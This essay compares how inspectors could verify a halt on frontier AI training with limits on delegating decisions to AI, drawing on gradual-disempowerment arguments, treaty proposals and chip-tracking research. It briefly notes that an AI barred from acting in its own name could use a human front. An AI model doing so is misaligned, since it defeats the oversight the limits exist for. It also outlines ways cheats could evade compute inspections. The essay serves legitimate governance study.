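# Verifying a halt on AI training compared with verifying limits on delegation to AI

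## The two remedies and the harm they are meant to prevent

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers of work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). In an AI takeover, the better-known scenario, AI systems instead seize control suddenly and against human wishes. Two broad kinds of rule might prevent gradual disempowerment. A training halt would stop companies from building more capable AI models. A limit on delegation would leave the models as they are and restrict what people may hand over to them. At first sight, a training halt seems far easier for an outside inspector to check, and the choice between the remedies depends partly on how much that advantage matters.

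### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest statement of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They note that economies, governments and cultures today mostly produce what people want, though unevenly and with terrible exceptions. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that it is mostly because the systems cannot run without people. That dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

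Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Customers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and customers can afford it because they are paid for their own work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be nothing more complex to move on to. Households would then lose wages as their main source of income, and producers would sell to whoever still had money, which might be other AI-run businesses.

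States depend on a similar bargain. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this bargain has already weakened in rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes. Their governments need citizens less and can act more independently of them. This is about the closest the argument comes to historical evidence, and the match is imperfect because oil states still rely on human officials and police. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI systems for policing and administration would need its citizens even less.

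Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to die out with that community. Once AI systems write, select and pass on a large share of what people read and watch, a harmful idea can survive the harm it does to the people who hold it.

People can lose control to AI even if no AI system wants power and no person plans the outcome. A firm that lets AI choose suppliers and allocate investment will act faster than a firm that waits for a manager to review each choice, and the slower firm loses business until it does the same. Governments face the same choice when a rival state automates its defence or administration. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, gives an example in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that presents his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the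 contracts and allocate the capital better than human competitors who use AI as an aid. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have every reason to leave the decisions to AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator thezvi explains that people can lose control in this way even if the AI systems understand their instructions, follow them faithfully and never conspire.

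Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy would shift the problem into politics. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, citizens would keep their purchasing power but depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies with growing AI revenues would also have the means to lobby against any correction. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over how the economy develops. In the worse one, they compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy, and eventually cannot afford necessities.

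The thesis is an argument from incentives, and critics have disputed individual steps in it. The economist Tyler Cowen, as thezvi reads him, assumes that people will control every AI system because they will own it. The reply is that ownership gives people little control if they let their systems run unattended because that earns more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more narrowly that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when all of these are gone. This point is more useful for designing rules, since it implies that rule-makers should worry less about how many decisions AI makes than about whether people could still take them back.

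Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, disputes the starting point. He was responding to a *New York Times* column in which Ezra Klein used "gradual disempowerment" to mean the surrender of our lives, one rational decision at a time, to systems we no longer understand. Fondacaro argues that the outcome depends much more on the institutions and markets into which AI arrives than on how intelligent it becomes. If he is right, that favours rules about use, because a training halt limits how intelligent models become but leaves institutions unchanged.

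### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies quarrelled publicly over whether people should hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, described a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

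Their reasoning starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less or stop. By the same logic, once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei favoured leaving life-and-death decisions to AI, though he said society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would one day lead research groups and give humans orders. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

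Rivals took the opposite position. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, *Newsweek*). He had also said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control is a terrible sales pitch, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* in The Straits Times.

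Amodei answered within hours that it was absurd to attribute the idea to him. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but that even if they were right, that would not justify giving up self-determination, and that the same goes for government by AI. He distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program. He wants such tasks automated where that saves lives, but would consider limits where AI builds the next generation of AI without meaningful supervision, and would slow or stop some uses that put people out of work too fast. Axios stood by its report.

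The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest. Castro notes that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. The claim about opinion inside Anthropic rests on unnamed sources. In the later piece *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi judged Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements but wondered what democratic control would mean in practice.

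Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but gradual disempowerment happens in between. No parliament would vote to be governed by AI, but a ministry could automate its benefit claims one year, its purchasing the next and the drafting of its regulations after that, each time because the software did the task better. Task-by-task automation can go as far as it has at Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September, according to the company's stock market filing, cited by The Straits Times. The newspaper also reports that Amodei did not say where he would draw the line on AI that improves itself.

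Other evidence suggests that many people in the industry expect a handover without welcoming it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrives. Ball told a Harvard audience that people in the industry agree on the handover because they think it inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Verification matters here because a company that expects its competitors to delegate, and sees no way to catch them breaking a promise not to, has little reason to limit its own delegation.

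Some critics shifted the argument from delegating to AI back to building it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether anyone should build such systems at all. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* argues that every plan for living with superintelligent AI ends in some kind of handover or something at least as bad, so the only real alternative is not to build it.

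### Training, use and checking

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and training creates or improves the model by adjusting them. For example, a company might train a new chatbot by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or sort a pile of job applications. Both use compute, the processing power that AI chips supply, and a data centre full of these chips supplies a lot of it. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four million billion billion operations, according to figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

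Delegation means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person or institution used to make. This can happen without an announcement. A loan officer who signs whatever the model recommends without reviewing the cases has delegated the lending decisions. Such nominal approval makes delegation hard to see from outside.

Verification is finding out whether people are following a rule, and enforcement is the response when they are not. An inspector who finds that a data centre is training a forbidden model has verified a violation, but the training continues until someone cuts the power or imposes sanctions. A rule can fail at either step, and a government that is willing to punish violations cannot do so unless it can find them.

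### Where each remedy acts

A training halt bans training runs above a set size, or bans the training of more capable models altogether. It applies before a model exists, so people could keep using existing models for any otherwise lawful purpose, but no stronger ones would follow. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a group of scientists, policymakers and actors called for a pause of this kind on superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have gone further and drafted a treaty. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on a race they said they could not safely slow alone.

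A limit on delegation reserves certain decisions for humans, or caps how far an AI system may act without them. It applies after training, when a bank, ministry or army deploys a model. Kulveit and colleagues list several versions: compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or trading in markets. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the stronger a firm's incentive to delegate despite the law. Countries that limit delegation may also fall behind those that don't, until the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least influence. On enforcement, thezvi argues more bluntly that an AI system barred from acting in its own name can find a person to act as its front, and that an official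 who cannot follow its reasoning and risks being replaced for slowing things down provides little oversight.

Most proposals for a halt were meant to prevent a takeover. Scher and colleagues say their main concern is misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals at odds with human interests, and they regard a halt as the only acceptable protection against it. They add that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, the misuse of powerful AI and instability between states, so people unconcerned about misalignment might support one too. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues for going further and removing AI chips. But a halt is less suited to preventing gradual disempowerment than to preventing takeover. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their influence through many small shifts, without any single great advance in AI, and a halt would leave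 every existing model available for use in further shifts.

A halt on AI training is attractive because it looks easier to verify than limits on delegation. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which is why Scher and colleagues consider verification practical. By contrast, a company needs only a subscription to have a model screen job applicants, and the only trace of that delegation may be a manager's habit of agreeing with the model. Even people who doubt that a pause in development can be coordinated should expect stopping deployment to be much harder, thezvi argues, because it would require far more intrusive rules, applied almost everywhere. But a halt applies before anyone has handed decisions to the model, while the harm arises later, in more offices than inspectors could visit.

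## How a halt on training would be checked

Inspectors can check a halt on AI training by counting the chips that training needs, since they cannot see a training run from outside. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a halt led by the United States and China, takes this approach. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. To make these limits checkable, the treaty also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, so one newer chip can count as several.

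A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, but chips in a training run sit idle part of the time while data moves between them. If they average 40% of full speed, each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 16 chips complete 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, they would take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 chips would take about seven hours.

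Frontier training runs use far more compute than the treaty allows. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. On the assumptions above, five months on 100,000 chips comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. The figure would be higher if the chips were faster than H100s.

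| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (roughly GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 5 months |

The 16-chip rule is effective for enforcing the ban, since few people would run a small cluster for five years to train one illegal model. It is much less effective for enforcing the approval rule, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Inspectors would probably learn of it only if the operator or an informer told them.

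Optimists about verification usually have frontier-sized runs in mind. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that states could quite possibly find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. Fithian compares cheating on that scale to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection instead of the Mona Lisa, and adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But verifying a treaty that bans runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more requires detecting violations 500 times smaller than Astra. Scher and colleagues chose this low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale.

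### Finding the chips that already exist

Companies and governments already own huge numbers of AI chips, so a treaty would have to begin with a census of them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, data on electricity use, public information and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site that its owner had not declared.

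The result resembles a stocktake. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a country received a million chips, but its data centres declare only 990,000. Inspectors then have to account for the other 10,000. Some will have failed or been scrapped, and their owners should be able to prove it. The rest may be in a warehouse, in another country or in a secret data centre. The inspectors would know how many chips to look for, but not where they are.

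Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for hidden data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to spot, and one training run can be split across several small ones. Chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors can start from the factories' records.

Fithian expects there to be good records of AI chip purchases. The chips are expensive, and a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment has a strong reason to tell the tax authorities, because it can write off the cost. Tax records are therefore strong evidence of what companies have bought. They are weaker evidence when a government wants to hide chips from a rival, since that government controls its own tax office. Inspectors would then have to rely on intelligence, the foreign seller's books and people willing to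 talk.

*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) reports an estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Again, whether that is enough depends on the size of the forbidden run. If governments missed 0.1%, that would leave 10,000 chips for every ten million in the world. A group with all 10,000 could cross the treaty's limit in about three days, but it would need four years to repeat Astra.

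*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the available policies by which of three problems they address. Authorities have to detect hidden capacity, meaning chips outside the system. They also have to stop chips inside the system from doing forbidden work, which the paper calls preventing escape, and prevent the uncontrolled acquisition of resources, so that nobody secretly builds a new stock. Its companion post, *Is a pause enforceable*, says the comparison covers eight earlier proposals and suggests that every policy may fail below some size of training run. Detecting hidden capacity is the part that becomes intractable as the facility needed for a run shrinks.

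### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make the equipment that produces them. The economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday describe the bottlenecks in Mint. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the fine circuits of advanced chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors, and the industry gets its high-purity quartz from a handful of places.

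Inspectors could start from a list of the chipmaking machines and the factories that own them. They would compare each factory's output with its shipments, and the shipments with the chips that arrive at declared data centres. If the figures match at every stage, the inspectors can conclude that the known factories have not supplied a hidden project. They also need some assurance that there are no unknown factories, which would be harder to hide because the machines are large and rare.

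China has tried to bring the whole supply chain inside its borders, and according to Fithian it has come closer than any other country but is still not very close. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Fithian thinks a state would find it very hard to build a complete supply chain secretly while rival intelligence services were looking for one. But if a superpower rejected the agreement and expanded its industry openly, other countries could only slow it down. Control of the supply chain therefore works best between governments that have both agreed to stop.

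Once a chip has left the factory, someone has to check that it stays where its buyer said it would. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, discuss checks that could be ready in about a year. Some establish where a chip is, some establish whether its buyer or user is legitimate, and some establish whether the user is using it for a prohibited purpose. They focus on US export controls but note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

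A chip can help prove its own location by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server gets a reply four milliseconds after sending its message, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. The owner does not have to admit an inspector or reveal the exact building. The replies must come from the right chip, so each chip signs them with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

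### Gathering the chips in monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose moving chips, once located, into data centres that inspectors can monitor. The 16-chip rule determines which owners are affected. A university group with two or three servers might keep them, while a company with a few hundred chips would have to hand them over to a monitored site or rent capacity there.

Inspectors can do much of the work at such a site with ordinary equipment. They count the chips, compare the total with the inventory and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. If the count matches and the footage is unbroken, they can conclude that the declared chips are still in the building, but they cannot tell what the chips are doing. Gathering chips in one place also makes enforcement quicker because, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, the operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a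 single point.

Scher and Thiergart would exclude from inspection data centres that cannot support a large training run, but they warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together. Under the treaty, even one such site is far too large to ignore, since 5,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

Under other plans, inspectors would check chips where they are already installed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses one in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters. Inspecting chips in place avoids moving equipment but gives inspectors more sites to visit.

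### Verifying what the chips are doing

The same chips can train models and run them, and a data centre full of H100s looks much the same doing either. The treaty therefore also needs workload verification, which means checking what known chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the aim as letting monitored chips run existing models while ruling out large-scale training, and notes that the method cannot reach chips in secret data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that if a dangerous model already existed, authorities would have to concentrate on inference, and measures aimed at training would matter less.

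One approach is to keep accounts. The data centre records which job each chip ran and for how long, and inspectors check enough of the entries to trust the total. Scher and Thiergart explain that the site then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. (One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour.)

Accounts that are complete enough to rule out another frontier-scale run can still be far too incomplete to enforce the treaty's limit. On the earlier assumptions, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use less than 0.1% of them, and inspectors would have to verify more than 99.9% of the site's work to rule it out from the accounts alone. Repeating Astra would take about 350 million chip-hours, or 40% of the annual total, so inspectors could rule out a repeat within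 the year by verifying a little over 60% of the work.

Inspectors can test the accounts by re-running samples of the declared work. The operator saves the program, the input data and the state of the model at regular intervals, and commits to this record before learning which parts the inspectors will choose. The inspectors pick a stretch at random, run it again on their own chips and compare the results. If the results match and the work takes about as long as the operator declared, the entry is probably true. If it takes half as long, the operator has to explain what the chips did in the remaining time.

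Re-running a sample of entries takes little computing. Suppose that each entry covers one chip for one hour, that one entry in 1,250 is false, and that a re-run always exposes a false entry. Inspectors who re-run about 3,750 entries then have a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry, and a site with 100,000 chips could do that much computing in a little over two minutes. Real jobs are spread over many chips, which makes the samples larger, but the main obstacle is secrecy. A company's programs and model weights are among its most valuable possessions, and a government may have military reasons to protect them. Inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the material, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

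Re-running also has a technical weakness. Large groups of chips do not always reproduce a calculation exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. A cheat could hide information in those differences and pass it from chip to chip under cover of ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes three measures, any one of which would make its author confident that training would be slowed substantially. Inspectors could recompute outputs to reduce the hidden channel below 0.01% of capacity, the site could prove what the chips were doing for more than 95% of their computation, or the site could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the half-finished model. The author knew of no prototype that reached the required level.

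Inspectors could look at physical signs such as power consumption instead of checking the work itself. To do this, they would need to know what training and inference look like at that site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to the code could supply labelled examples. They regard this method as difficult because a state that wanted to cheat could still try to make one activity resemble the other.

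Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data in the form of gradients, the calculated changes to the model's weights, while a chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could serve customers but would be nearly useless as part of a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this requires only physical access and minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not have to see any code. But 128 chips on their own could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. The connection limit would prevent the training of another Astra, which would take such a group about 300 years, but enforcing the treaty would also require other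 checks.

A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, would attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job and control which other chips the chip communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Inspectors would then get evidence from the hardware instead of having to trust the operator's records.

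*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that no single method has to be sufficient. One layer consists of security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone who defeated the chips' security would still have to evade the external devices and keep every engineer quiet. The scheme is persuasive to the extent that the layers can fail separately, but a government that controlled the building, the engineers and the supply of chips could attack several at once. Many of the devices also do not exist yet.

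### The hardwired pause

Workload verification is hard because ordinary AI chips can both train models and run them. In October 2026, Krueger, Fithian, Holliday and other researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would remove this problem. Factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train new frontier models. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available.

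Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip is optimised for running finished models and restricts certain operations that training requires. It could also be limited to approved models that have passed safety tests. The most restrictive version has the weights of a particular model built into its circuits, so a training program cannot change them. Inspectors would examine the design and check that the factory was following it. If the design was sound, they could conclude that the chip was no use for frontier training, whoever owned it. Krueger stresses that this would hold even if someone stole the chip or smuggled it abroad. An ordinary chip, by contrast, needs monitoring for as long as it works.

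If inspectors rely on accounts of chip use, every new data centre adds chip-hours that they have to verify. A hardwired pause would let companies build more capacity for running models without adding capacity for training them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday see this as an advantage of the plan, because countries would keep the economic benefits of inference. They would also allow scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

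The authors expect the pause to last perhaps ten years, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They concede that inspectors may never find someone who trains a small model on a single computer. They are concerned with models well beyond Astra, which they estimate would take hundreds of thousands of chips months or years to train. A cheat would have to assemble that many chips and convince the world throughout that they were for something else, such as profitable inference. The authors also argue that detection need not be certain, because a government tempted by an early gain would have to weigh it against losing the agreement.

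The plan is weakest during the transition to the new chips. Factories need time to produce them, and the old chips can still be used for training until someone removes them. During those years the plan needs the same census and workload checks as the treaty, and the article in Mint acknowledges that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census. Fithian says that much work has gone into tools for verifying that a training-capable chip is not training, but that they will probably take some time to become reliable. Fithian considers this less of a problem because frontier training is so large in scale that a violation would be enormous, and imperfect tools could still catch it.

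The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to stop if each can confirm that the other has. Holliday suspects that finding the political will may be the hardest part.

### What inspectors could use today

A government that signed the treaty now could count chips, check sales records, interview engineers and put cameras in data centres. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access, but that most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research and development. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about a year for their export checks is more encouraging, but those checks may be too weak to stop a state even if they stop smugglers.

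Some of the hardware exists in an early form. Nvidia's chips have a feature called confidential computing, which can ensure that only code approved by both sides runs in a protected area, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced government. According to Turing Post, the start-up Taalas has raised $169 million and is demonstrating a product that turns one specific model into hardware. Model-specific chips have had limited commercial appeal because companies replace their frontier models so often, but Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause to make them more attractive. A chip that ran several approved models and no others would be harder to make, because its lock would have to survive attack by an owner with a laboratory.

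Other tools are still only plans. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In November 2026 Fithian still described the verification tools as under development. Scher and Thiergart also wanted work to start early on a data centre that rival governments would all trust with their secrets, because inspectors cannot safely re-run the most sensitive work without one.

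Until these tools are ready, a treaty would have to rely on giving inspectors access. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, examine its cables and question its staff need less evidence from the chips themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two options for states that do not trust the monitoring. They could give each other full visibility into the work on their chips, which would expose company and state secrets. As a last resort, they could switch off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from the rival state confirm that the chips had no power. This would require almost no new technology, but it would shut down the existing AI services that Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to preserve.

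## What could weaken the checks on training

Inspectors can check a training halt because a frontier run takes more chips than anyone can easily hide. This check weakens if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, or to spread one run over many small sites. It also weakens if governments overlook a large facility, or if companies can make existing models much better without another large run.

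### Better algorithms

Researchers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by improving the training method or the data. The field calls this algorithmic progress. A 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell roughly threefold each year. The uncertainty is wide, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

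Even the middle of that range, a threefold fall each year in the chips needed, would undermine a chip count within a decade. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one would take about 410 chips after five years. After eight years it would take about 15, which is within the 16 that the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored, and after ten years it would take fewer than two.

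The treaty's limit on the size of a run would fail sooner. Training GPT-6 Astra took roughly 500 times the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP, but if algorithmic progress keeps cutting the compute needed threefold each year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model within six years. Authorities could lower the limit, but then they would have to find and monitor smaller clusters. Chips are also getting cheaper, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Together with the algorithmic progress, that makes a given capability about 4.5 times cheaper to train each year.

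Threefold is a historical estimate, and newer estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses a rate of 3.2, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. But that rate is only indirect evidence about training, because it comes from the falling price of running open-weight models, after subtracting hardware gains. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly, a method it describes as quite unreliable, and gets estimates from twofold to 400-fold. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, which drafted the treaty, measures how quickly cheaper models catch up with earlier ones.

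A halt might slow this progress considerably, because some improvements bring large gains only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in tiny runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, much of it came from companies using the same few ideas in ever larger runs rather than from steady invention.

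A halt would stop runs from growing and would also make it harder to find new methods whose gains increase with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says researchers have to test such a method at several scales, since one that doubles efficiency in a small run might multiply it a thousandfold in a large one, and a halt would make the large tests illegal. In an extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), AI capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing, but the paper warns that researchers might respond by getting better at small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The experimental evidence is also limited, because the runs with the older network type stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the rest of the comparison is extrapolation.

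Ho suspects that better data explains much of the progress. One way to improve data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Under a halt, people could still distil existing models into smaller ones, but no stronger models would appear for them to copy. Distillation would therefore probably spread today's abilities faster than it created new ones.

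Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. The figure came from correspondence with the treaty's authors, who have an interest in its being low, and nobody has observed a halt. But the difference it makes is enormous:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years (100,000 today) | Chips needed after 10 years | Time until 16 chips are enough | Time until Astra's equal fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
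|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption for a halt) | 13,000 | 1,700 | 22 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold (historical estimate) | 410 | fewer than 2 | 8 years | 6 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 1 | 1 | 4 years | 3 years |

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally keep the chips for a training run close together because the chips exchange data constantly. Newer methods let separate sites work alone and combine their results only occasionally, over ordinary internet connections. Each site could then be too small to require registration, even though the whole run broke the treaty. These methods also weaken limits on the connections between groups of chips, because a run would need much less communication between them.

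Rahman built a simulator to estimate what such a run would cost. The hardware for a run just above the treaty's limit would cost less than $2 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, still smaller than Astra's, would take $3.8 billion, because coordination wastes more compute as the number of sites grows. The larger figure is much less certain, because Rahman had to extrapolate a long way from the biggest published run of this type, which used less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

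Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is more reassuring about the frontier. It reports that the largest training runs spread over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Jaime Sevilla, who wrote it, doubts that the small companies behind these runs can gather enough chips this decade. A run spread over 10,000 sites might also need six times as much compute as a conventional one for the same result.

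But that forecast is for a world without a halt. Large companies have little reason to spread their training over the internet today because they can build more efficient data centres. A halt would remove that option, and a rich developer determined to continue might accept the extra cost. A halt would also stop the frontier from moving further ahead of distributed training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

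A halt would also make slow training more worthwhile. At present, a developer who trains one model for a year will probably lose to a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. With the much slower growth that Rahman assumes under the treaty, T rises to 740 days. A cheat could therefore use fewer chips, but would have to keep the training secret for about two years.

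Rahman's best answer to spread-out training is to track chips. Such training wastes compute, so it needs more chips in total, and these would be hard to get if a registry covered most of the world's stock. Rahman would also require owners to register smaller clusters with high-memory chips, because memory limits the size of the model a site can train. Whistleblower programmes and challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at short notice) would cover some of what the registry missed. Rahman has little faith in monitoring internet traffic.

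### Undeclared facilities

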